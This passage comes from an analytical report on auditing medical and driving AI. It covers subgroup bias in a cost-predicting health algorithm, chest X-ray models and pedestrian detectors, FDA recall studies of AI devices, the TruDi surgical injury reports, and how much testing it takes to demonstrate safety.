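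A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), used a pass mark set in advance: the data for a subgroup had to rule out the AI being more than 5 percentage points worse than the first human reader. In one band of neighbourhood deprivation, the AI's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, but it failed because the uncertainty interval for the difference ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher.

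Rare diseases leave even fewer cases to compare. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) audits chest X-ray models on uncommon findings. In one of its two test sets, which has 1,500 X-ray studies, the five rarest findings had 56 positive cases in total. One of them had only three, too few to compare women with men.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

An algorithm can be equally accurate for two groups and still put one at a disadvantage if it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

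The researchers had access that outside auditors rarely get: they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. If the score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor was asked to consider the programme for them.

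At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Differences in how doctors record diagnoses are unlikely to explain this, because measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with equal scores.

The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs for the next year, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so an accurate forecast of cost underestimates how ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs,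 including discrimination, lower trust in the health system, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance.

The algorithm would have passed a test against its specification, which was to predict cost. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness, because its developers used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. Cost was still a defensible choice, since the programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

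To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
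| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which is a drawback for a health system concerned mainly with its budget.

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new target could achieve in practice.

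Doctors made the final choice for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

The researchers took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, they were still working on a version for a future product, and the researchers were unpaid.

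The study did not measure how many patients got sicker because the algorithm ranked them too low. It also uses the number of chronic conditions as a measure of need, but a patient with one badly controlled disease may benefit more from a nurse's attention than a patient with four mild ones. The blood tests only partly address this problem.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Models that predict disease from chest X-rays can have different error rates for different groups of people. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on public X-ray collections from three American hospitals, separately and combined (707,626 images in all). They focused on the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of ill patients whom the model labels "no finding", meaning that it detected no disease.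 If a hospital used such a model to decide whose X-ray a doctor should read first, those patients would go to the back of the queue.

Only the data from Boston included race and type of insurance. In those data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women.

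Groups with more underdiagnosis (missed disease) tended to have less overdiagnosis (healthy patients marked as ill). The researchers took this as a sign of selective bias, because random noise would have raised both kinds of error. But in data from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, the model missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80. The institutes' hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its scientists are studying, and the test set had few people over 80.

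Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that this experiment could not show whether the models were biased, though they did not claim that the models were fair. Their first objection was that disease is more common in some groups than in others. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women.

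Here is how that can produce a gap, with invented numbers. Suppose a faint shadow is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. If 30% of one group is ill and 10% of another, the chance that a patient with the shadow is ill is

(4 × 0.3) / (4 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 63% in the first group, and

(4 × 0.1) / (4 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 31% in the second.

A model that can tell the groups apart, as X-ray models often can, might learn both figures correctly. With a threshold of 50%, it would flag the shadow in the first group but not in the second. It would therefore miss more of the ill patients in the second group and falsely flag fewer of the healthy ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this same pattern, so the pattern alone can't show whether a model has learned doctors' prejudices or how common the disease is in each group.

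The second objection concerns the collections' labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. Nobody had examined each X-ray again. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, concedes that such labels are "silver" at best. Bernhardt and colleagues add that in the Stanford data the software's "no finding" label scored as low as 0.76 against radiologists' own readings, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

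The reports may also contain the doctors' mistakes. If doctors overlook disease more often in Black patients, the test labels will be wrong in the same way as the training labels. A model that copied those mistakes would look accurate, and one that found the overlooked disease would appear to raise false alarms. These label errors would tend to hide underdiagnosis, so they are a poor explanation for the high rates in Boston, and differences in disease prevalence are a better one.

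Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that hospitals should still want equal rates of underdiagnosis, because a missed patient waits for treatment whatever the cause, and they proposed that regulators check for underdiagnosis before approving a product. They seem right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues explain that developers can correct for different disease rates by adjusting thresholds or reweighting the data, but if labels are wrong more often for one group, experts usually have to read the images again.

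An audit's result also depends on the measure used. Among patients to whom the model gave "no finding", smaller shares of women and young people were actually ill than of men and older people. By that measure, the model served women and young people better. When disease is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model cannot equalise all three of these error rates between the groups: the share of ill patients it misses, the share of healthy patients it flags, and the share of its "no finding" results that are wrong.

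*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), the largest recent audit here, supports the threshold explanation. It covers 702,206 chest, skin and retinal images from ten public datasets. For chest X-rays, it compares groups within the same hospital so that differences between hospitals are not mistaken for differences between races. Race groups did not differ significantly in AUC, but they did differ in false-positive rate at a shared threshold. Women and men differed significantly in AUC in only one dataset.

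If the models rank patients about equally well in every group, much of the unfairness comes from where the developer sets the threshold, which is easier to change than the network. But a fair ranking does not help a patient if the hospital applies an unsuitable threshold to it. An audit that reports only AUC, as many do, could miss this problem completely.

Newer kinds of model still show these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tests models that learn from images and text together. In the Boston data, their underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. Disease is much more common in old age, which may explain a good part of the difference.

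These are mostly research models, and there is less evidence on the products hospitals buy. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed the published validation studies of commercial radiology software to find out how often they reported results by sex, age or race.

### Skin tone and age in pedestrian detection

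Labels are less of a problem in street photographs, because anyone can check whether a person is there. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) sorted pedestrians from a large driving dataset into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups, using a scale that dermatologists designed to predict sunburn. They then tested eight detectors on 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

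A detector draws a box around each person it finds. Testers divide the area that this box shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover, and count a detection if the result exceeds a threshold. If the detector's box is the right size but a fifth of its width too far to one side, the two boxes share 80% of one box's area and together cover 120% of it, so the result is 67%. This counts as a detection at the common threshold of 50% but not at the stricter one of 75%.

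At the strict threshold, the average precision, a combined score for finding people and avoiding false detections, was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At the looser threshold, it was 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally often but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. A badly placed box could still matter, for instance if a car uses it to estimate distance, but it is a much less serious failure than missing a person.

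The gap remained after the researchers removed people who were partly hidden. Darkness did not explain it either, although the night-time sample included only 15 people with darker skin. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the precision for darker-skinned people could be off by 17 points in either direction, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians. They were fairly confident because the gap appeared in every model they tried. But all the models were tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement is weak evidence that another 100 would give the same result.

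Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets, measuring the share of people each detector missed at the 50% threshold. Their first preprint, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported large gaps by both age and skin tone. The later version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, still reports the gap by age but no longer reports one by skin tone.

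| Difference in the share of people missed | First preprint | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Children compared with adults | 19.67 points more | 20.14 points more |
| Darker skin compared with lighter, overall | 7.52 points more | 0.44 points fewer |
| Darker skin compared with lighter, by day | 7.14 points more | 0.15 points fewer |
| Darker skin compared with lighter, at night | 9.86 points more | 3.16 points fewer |

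Both versions count 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, so the change probably came from how the team ran or scored the detectors rather than from new photographs. In the later version, three detectors show a significant difference by skin tone, but they miss lighter-skinned people more often. Citations of the 7.52 points or the original title refer to a result that the researchers have since replaced. The new figure also fits better with Wilson and colleagues, who found almost no gap at the same 50% threshold.

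The result for children is much stronger. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. On average, they missed 44% of children and 24% of adults. At night, they missed 63% of children and 38% of adults. The images contained only 591 children, but that is enough to establish a gap of 20 points.

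Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. That would explain the gap, but the gap would be just as dangerous. A child 1.1 metres tall who is 20 metres away looks as tall to a camera as a 1.76-metre adult at 32 metres. If a person must appear a certain height in the image to be detected, a car approaching at 30 mph would detect the child about 0.9 seconds later than the adult.

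The detectors also differed greatly in how many people they missed. Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, missed 26% of children, while each of the four specialised pedestrian detectors missed at least a third of adults. Faster R-CNN was therefore more likely to detect a child than any of the others were to detect an adult. Yet it had a wider gap between children and adults than they did, so a small gap does not show that a detector is safe.

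### From photographs to cars

All of these detectors work on single photographs, and Wilson and colleagues call theirs "research-grade". Developers of robotaxis use their own networks and combine cameras with lidar and radar, which do not depend on daylight. A car also gets many chances to detect the same person. If a detector missed a child in 44% of frames, and the misses were independent, it would miss the child in ten consecutive frames about 0.03% of the time.

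But errors in successive frames are not independent, because a child who is hard to detect in one frame, due to size or dark clothes, will usually be hard to detect a tenth of a second later. Other sensors help, although a child is a smaller target for lidar too. The studies therefore cannot show how often any car on the road misses a child. They give engineers a good reason to measure it, and a company with a large fleet is far better placed to do so than a university.

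None of the crash investigations described earlier traced a crash to software detecting some groups of people less reliably than others. Li and colleagues mention the Tempe crash only to show that automated cars can kill. In that crash, Uber's software detected the woman in time but mispredicted her path. Cruise's software got the pedestrian's position wrong. Investigators are still examining the crash in which a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica.

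A single crash would rarely show that a car was worse at detecting children than adults, because investigators would also need its record with thousands of other pedestrians. The lack of a crash traced to this gap is therefore weak evidence that the gap does no harm.

### Closing a gap

If a threshold suits one group badly, one remedy is to give each group its own. In the example with the shadow, a threshold of 30% for the second group would flag the patients the model had been missing. But only 31% of these patients would be ill, so many healthy people would be called back for further tests.

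Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list other difficulties. The hospital must know which group each patient belongs to, and people do not always describe their race consistently. For small groups, the right threshold is as uncertain as the detection rate in the example of 50 people. Each added characteristic also multiplies the number of thresholds, so two sexes, five age bands and six racial categories require 60.

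Equalising both the false positive rate and the false negative rate is harder than equalising one of them. Each group has its own ROC curve, and two groups can have the same pair of error rates only where their curves meet. If the model is better for one group at every threshold, the developer would have to add random mistakes to that group's results, which harms those patients without helping anyone else.

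Changes to training can accidentally have the same effect. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares several ways to reduce differences between age groups. Balanced sampling evens out the groups in the training data, Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, and a neutraliser edits each image to hide signs of the patient's age or sex. The table gives the median over 15 findings.

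| Method | AUC for the worst-served age group | Gap between best and worst age group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.052 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.737 | 0.049 |
| Mixup | 0.609 | 0.026 |
| Neutraliser (convolutional version) | 0.490 | 0.019 |

Mixup halved the gap between groups but made the model far less accurate for the worst-served group. The neutraliser had the smallest gap but was no better than chance for that group. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have chosen the neutraliser, even though it was the least useful model in the table.

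Some corrections avoid this kind of trade-off. Wilson and colleagues retrained a detector so that errors on darker-skinned pedestrians counted three times as much. Its precision at the strict threshold rose for both groups, from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned pedestrians and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned ones, though the gap shrank only slightly. Giving the cost-predicting algorithm a better target removed most of its bias without treating people differently by race. Developers are most likely to face a trade-off when the data and the target are already as good as they can make them.

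A correction that works at one hospital may fail at another, for much the same reasons that overall accuracy often drops. Thresholds that balance the errors at one site depend on how common the disease is in each group there. If 30% of the second group were ill at a new hospital instead of 10%, its special threshold would no longer be needed and would only add false alarms. The X-ray study suggests that a developer who lowered the threshold for women because of the Boston results, and then sold the model to the hospital in Maryland, would have made the adjustment for women when men needed it.

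## Device registries: does missing validation predict recalls?

Most of the audits above tested research models, but the FDA keeps public records on more than a thousand AI devices that companies can sell. Researchers have used these records to study whether devices that reached the market without published clinical testing were recalled more often. Two teams worked from nearly the same list of devices. One found that devices without published testing had almost three times the odds of a recall, while the other found a much smaller effect that could be zero.

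### What the records contain

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. The FDA says the list is not comprehensive, because the agency compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in each device's public summary or classification. A device whose summary never mentions AI can therefore be missing, and so can software that the agency never authorised, such as Epic's first sepsis model. The agency regulates only some health-care AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

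The public summaries leave out most of what a company may submit. If a summary includes no clinical study, outsiders cannot tell from it whether the company did one.

The FDA also keeps a database of device recalls. Companies usually start these recalls themselves, and the FDA grades them from class I, the most serious, to class III.

Reports of injuries and malfunctions go into another database, MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, and doctors and patients may also file reports. The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* against using the reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are wrong, and the database does not record how often people use each device.

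Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose meter accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. These two products may not be unusually bad, since a diligent manufacturer files more reports. The paper attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but according to its own breakdown by product type, no four devices could account for more than 82%.

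All 943 reports also omitted the location of the event, and 32% omitted the date. Two were classed as deaths, but nothing in either description suggested that the device was involved. Babic and colleagues argue that the reporting categories suit hardware faults better than AI errors. If a model misses disease more often in one group of patients, each miss looks like an isolated mistake, and a doctor who trusts the result may never discover it.

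### What companies published at clearance

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviews the FDA documents for all 903 AI devices listed by the end of August 2024. About 97% came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial.

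The documents recorded a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and the absence of one for 218, and had no information either way for 180. Even reported studies could be hard to assess, because about half of the 505 devices had no stated study design and only 183 had a sensitivity figure. Results by sex were available for 145 devices (16% of the whole list) and results by age for 117 (13%). The researchers did not count results by race.

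Few companies have tested whether their AI devices help patients (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). Some products, such as software that sorts a radiologist's worklist, have little need for a clinical study.

### The first study: an odds ratio of 2.8

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 listed devices to the recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. It counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, for a total of 182 events, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors.

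The odds of a recall are the number of devices with a recall divided by the number without one. If 10 out of 110 devices have a recall, the odds are 10/100, or 0.1. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For devices without reported clinical validation, the ratio was 2.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.7. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The whole interval is above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the association.

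Lee and colleagues also found that 79 of the 182 recall events (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the figure they cite for all 510(k) devices. This is the share of recalls that came early, so news reports are wrong to restate it as twice the recall rate. A device's chance of a recall in its first year was only 3.4%. A young group of devices will also show a large share of early recalls whatever its risk, because a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its third year.

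AI devices have had fewer recalls than other devices so far by the broader measure. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (2026) reports a recall rate of 11.4% for all devices outside plastic surgery that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route from 2008 to 2023. Those devices have been on the market longer on average than AI devices, which accounts for some of the difference.

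### The second study: a hazard ratio of 1.39

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the time from authorisation to recall using Windecker and colleagues' list of 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The hazard is the rate at which devices that have not yet been recalled get their first recall, and a hazard ratio compares this rate between two groups. Unlike a simple odds ratio, it accounts for differences in how long devices have been on the market.

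The hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that interval. The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect. It is also compatible with a recall rate 16% lower or 3.5 times as high, and it includes the 2.8 from the first study.

Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe the risk as higher, because they had decided to report any effect with at least an 80% probability of being above or below 1. This test is lenient, since about 40% of variables with no effect would pass it in one direction or the other in a simple model without prior assumptions, though their model makes such false findings less common.

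The 1.39 compares devices with a reported study to devices whose documents don't indicate whether there was one. Most readers would want a comparison with devices reported to have had no study, and for those the model's predictions imply a ratio of about 1.3. The model predicts that 4.9% of typical devices without a study would have a recall within a year, compared with 3.7% of those with one, but both predictions are very uncertain.

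### Why the estimates differ

Before any adjustment, the data of Ren and colleagues look much like the first study's result. Of the 398 devices with no reported study, 30 had a recall. Of the 505 with one, 13 did. The odds ratio is

(30/368) / (13/492) ≈ 3.1,

with a confidence interval of about 1.6 to 6.0. When an event is this rare, odds ratios and hazard ratios usually come out close together, so the choice of measure explains little of the gap between 2.8 and 1.39. Most of it must come from the statistical model.

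Unlike the first model, the second adjusted for hardware. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment, but 2.1% of those that are software alone. Assuming these rates are the same with or without a clinical study, hardware would explain the entire difference in recalls if 54% of the devices without a reported study contained equipment, compared with 5% of those with one. The true split is probably less extreme, but a company can often get equipment cleared on bench tests, so hardware could well explain part of the association.

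Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after the device went on sale, which is harder to defend. If poor validation leads to malfunctions and malfunctions lead to recalls, comparing devices with equal malfunctions hides part of the effect of poor validation. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs would likewise understate the danger of smoking. Some of the reports were safety notices from manufacturers in Europe, and these notices may announce the same correction as the recall.

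The model also had more than 30 variables and only 43 recalled devices to learn from, so an ordinary analysis could easily have mistaken noise for real patterns. To prevent this, the researchers assumed in advance that only about five variables mattered, and the model pulled weakly supported effects towards a ratio of 1. This precaution is reasonable, but it also shrinks real effects of moderate size.

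How the teams classified validation seems to matter less. Lee and colleagues sorted devices into those with no validation, a test on existing data or a prospective trial, while Ren and colleagues separated "no study" from "not stated". Ren and colleagues' two groups had similar recall rates, 7.8% and 7.2%, so merging them changes little. Both teams relied on the FDA's public documents, so both would have misclassified a device with an unpublished study.

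The count of recalled devices is a bigger concern. The first team found 60, and the second found 43 only three months earlier. At the rate of recalls in the first study, three months would add about five, so the teams probably matched recalls to devices differently. A difference of a few devices can change the odds ratio substantially. If five of the 30 recalled devices without a reported study had actually had one, the odds ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.9.

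Counting the same device several times affects the finding that public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of recalls. The 2.8 figure is unaffected because it is based on whether a device had any recall.

The maker is another possible confounder, because it may influence both validation and recalls and so create a misleading link between them. In the first study, having a publicly traded maker had an odds ratio of 5.9, twice that of missing validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too early. But public companies are also likely to be larger and to sell more units, so more people could notice a fault. The first study adjusted for public ownership but not for sales, and the second had no variable for the maker's size. If large companies validate less, leaving out size should have made the second estimate too high, so this omission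 does not explain why that estimate was lower.

Tinglong Dai, a co-author of the first study, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The data do not establish this, because although the vast majority of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials, as Dai pointed out, the same is true of devices without a recall. Windecker and colleagues could identify a prospective study for only 53 of the 903 devices.

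*PROACTIVE-AI* (2026), a tool for predicting recalls, gives the number of patients in clinical trials more weight than any other variable. Its developers built the tool on the first study's data, yet they present this result as independent support for that study.

### Recalls as a measure of safety

If validation prevented recalls, the devices with the most thorough studies should have the fewest recalls. The figures from Windecker and colleagues let us check this.

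| Clinical study in the FDA documents | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective, including randomised | 53 | 4 (7.5%) |
| Retrospective | 193 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Reported, but design not stated | 259 | 8 (3.1%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated whether there was one | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices with a prospective study had recalls about as often as devices with no study. The prospective group had only four recalls, too few for a firm conclusion, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. Still, the pattern suggests that the type of device affects recall rates. Developers of image-reading software can cheaply test it on old scans, whereas a company may run a prospective trial because its device is riskier or harder to assess.

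A much larger study of medical devices in general found the same kind of reversal. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, followed 28,556 devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017. Devices that went through premarket approval, the stricter route for high-risk devices that requires clinical evidence, had a hazard of recall 2.74 times that of 510(k) devices, and 7.30 times for the most dangerous class of recall. These devices, such as pacemakers, can do more harm, and companies and regulators watch them more closely after approval, so their higher recall rate is not evidence that clinical trials cause recalls.

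Earlier research often concluded that 510(k) devices were more dangerous, partly because it looked only at recalled devices. About 97% of recalled devices had come through the 510(k) route, but so had 99% of all devices.

Some recalls also have little to do with AI. The first study included 27 recall events for physical or biochemical hazards, which testing a model's accuracy would be unlikely to prevent. A recall's class also doesn't reliably reflect the harm to patients. Dubin and colleagues give the example of a metal hip implant whose class II recall had a far larger effect on public health than the class I recall of a surgical stapler. Bayer took its Essure sterilisation device off the market without any formal recall, so it would count as safe in a study of recalls.

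### A disputed series of injuries

Adverse event reports can describe harm to individual patients, which the recall studies do not measure. In a February 2026 investigation, republished in full by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), Reuters found at least 1,401 such reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16, found one real miss, and knew of no harm to patients.

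The most serious reports concerned the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. The device had been on the market for roughly three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the announcement, the agency received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these unconfirmed reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them after the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon allegedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery.

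The reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. Surgeons may have used the system more often or reported problems more readily in the later period, but no figures for either are public, so the increase alone doesn't show that the system became more dangerous. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

Both stroke patients sued. One alleges that the product was arguably safer before the AI was added, and the other alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not verify these allegations. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device.

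Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and the system or its AI.

The court record so far does not settle the question. In June 2024, the Texas Court of Appeals' *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024) directed a trial court to deny one patient's petition to question a company representative before suing. According to Law360's *Texas Court* (2024), the lawyer's statements did not meet the legal requirements for such questioning. The ruling did not address what caused the stroke. Mealey's' *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) appears to cover the other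 case, in which the two sides were still arguing over access to evidence in February 2026.

To prove that the AI caused an injury, an expert would have to show that the system displayed the wrong position, that the machine-learning component produced the error, and that the surgeon relied on it. The second step may be the hardest, because Acclarent says the AI recognises parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points, but most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI.

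## How much testing would be enough

Accidents, recalls and audits reveal failures after someone has encountered them. Before a release, a company usually has only a record of tests without a serious failure. Statisticians can calculate how much safety such a record demonstrates, which is very little when the failures in question are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and one trial does not affect another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

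(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times without killing anyone. From that record, we can say with 95% confidence only that their rate of fatal crashes was below 6 per 100,000 runs. At the 2013 American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about one death in 8 million runs. The upper bound for Uber's cars is roughly 490 times that rate. A driver 100 times as dangerous as the average would still have had a 54% chance of completing all 50,000 runs without a death.

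### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. The rule of three gives the answer:

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That is a minimum, because a car can be safe enough and still fail the test by causing a death. Over that distance, a car exactly as safe as the average driver would cause three deaths on average, so it would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74% of the time.

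If deaths do occur, the company must measure their rate, which takes far more driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's figures in miles, all at 95% confidence.

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
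| Show a rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the second row depend on the number of events. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events, so to measure its death rate the company would have to wait for about 96 deaths. The death rate for human drivers may also change in the meantime. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

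In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Derek Jones objected that a fleet of 100 cars is an arbitrary choice. With 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. By the same arithmetic, 275 million miles would take about five months. This is a fair point about large fleets, but 100,000 cars in daily use would already be on the market, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove before release. Strigini (2025), who studies software reliability at City University in London, defended their calculation in the same discussion and stated its main assumption, that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

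### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three requires independent trials, and 50,000 laps of one loop are not independent. The cars passed the same junctions with the same map, so each lap added little to what the earlier ones had shown. If 100 laps gave as much evidence as one independent trial, Uber's 50,000 laps would count as 500 trials, and the bound would rise from 0.006% to 0.6%.

The software also has to stay the same throughout testing. According to the NTSB, the Tempe car was running version 2018.071.3pl. That number appears to include a date, the 71st day of 2018, which was six days before the crash. If so, few of the 50,000 runs could have used that version. Uber had also changed the human part of the system the previous autumn, when it removed the second operator.

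Finally, the tests must resemble actual use. The city of Tempe counted 66 people on foot near the crash site over 24 hours in June 2018, and the NTSB suspected that a nearby concert had raised the number, so the cars probably met nobody crossing there on most laps. When they did meet a jaywalker, the operator could brake, and the lap would still count as free of crashes. Uber's record therefore reflects the software and an operator together, and is little evidence of how safe the software is with an operator who is watching television.

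Engineers cannot easily correct for a difference in conditions. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out that a program's reliability varies widely between users, and that nobody had a method for calculating its reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

### Why each release weakens the evidence

When a company fixes a fault, it creates a different program. Most statistical models of debugging assume that fixes work. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this assumption is unacceptable for safety-critical software, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They think the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

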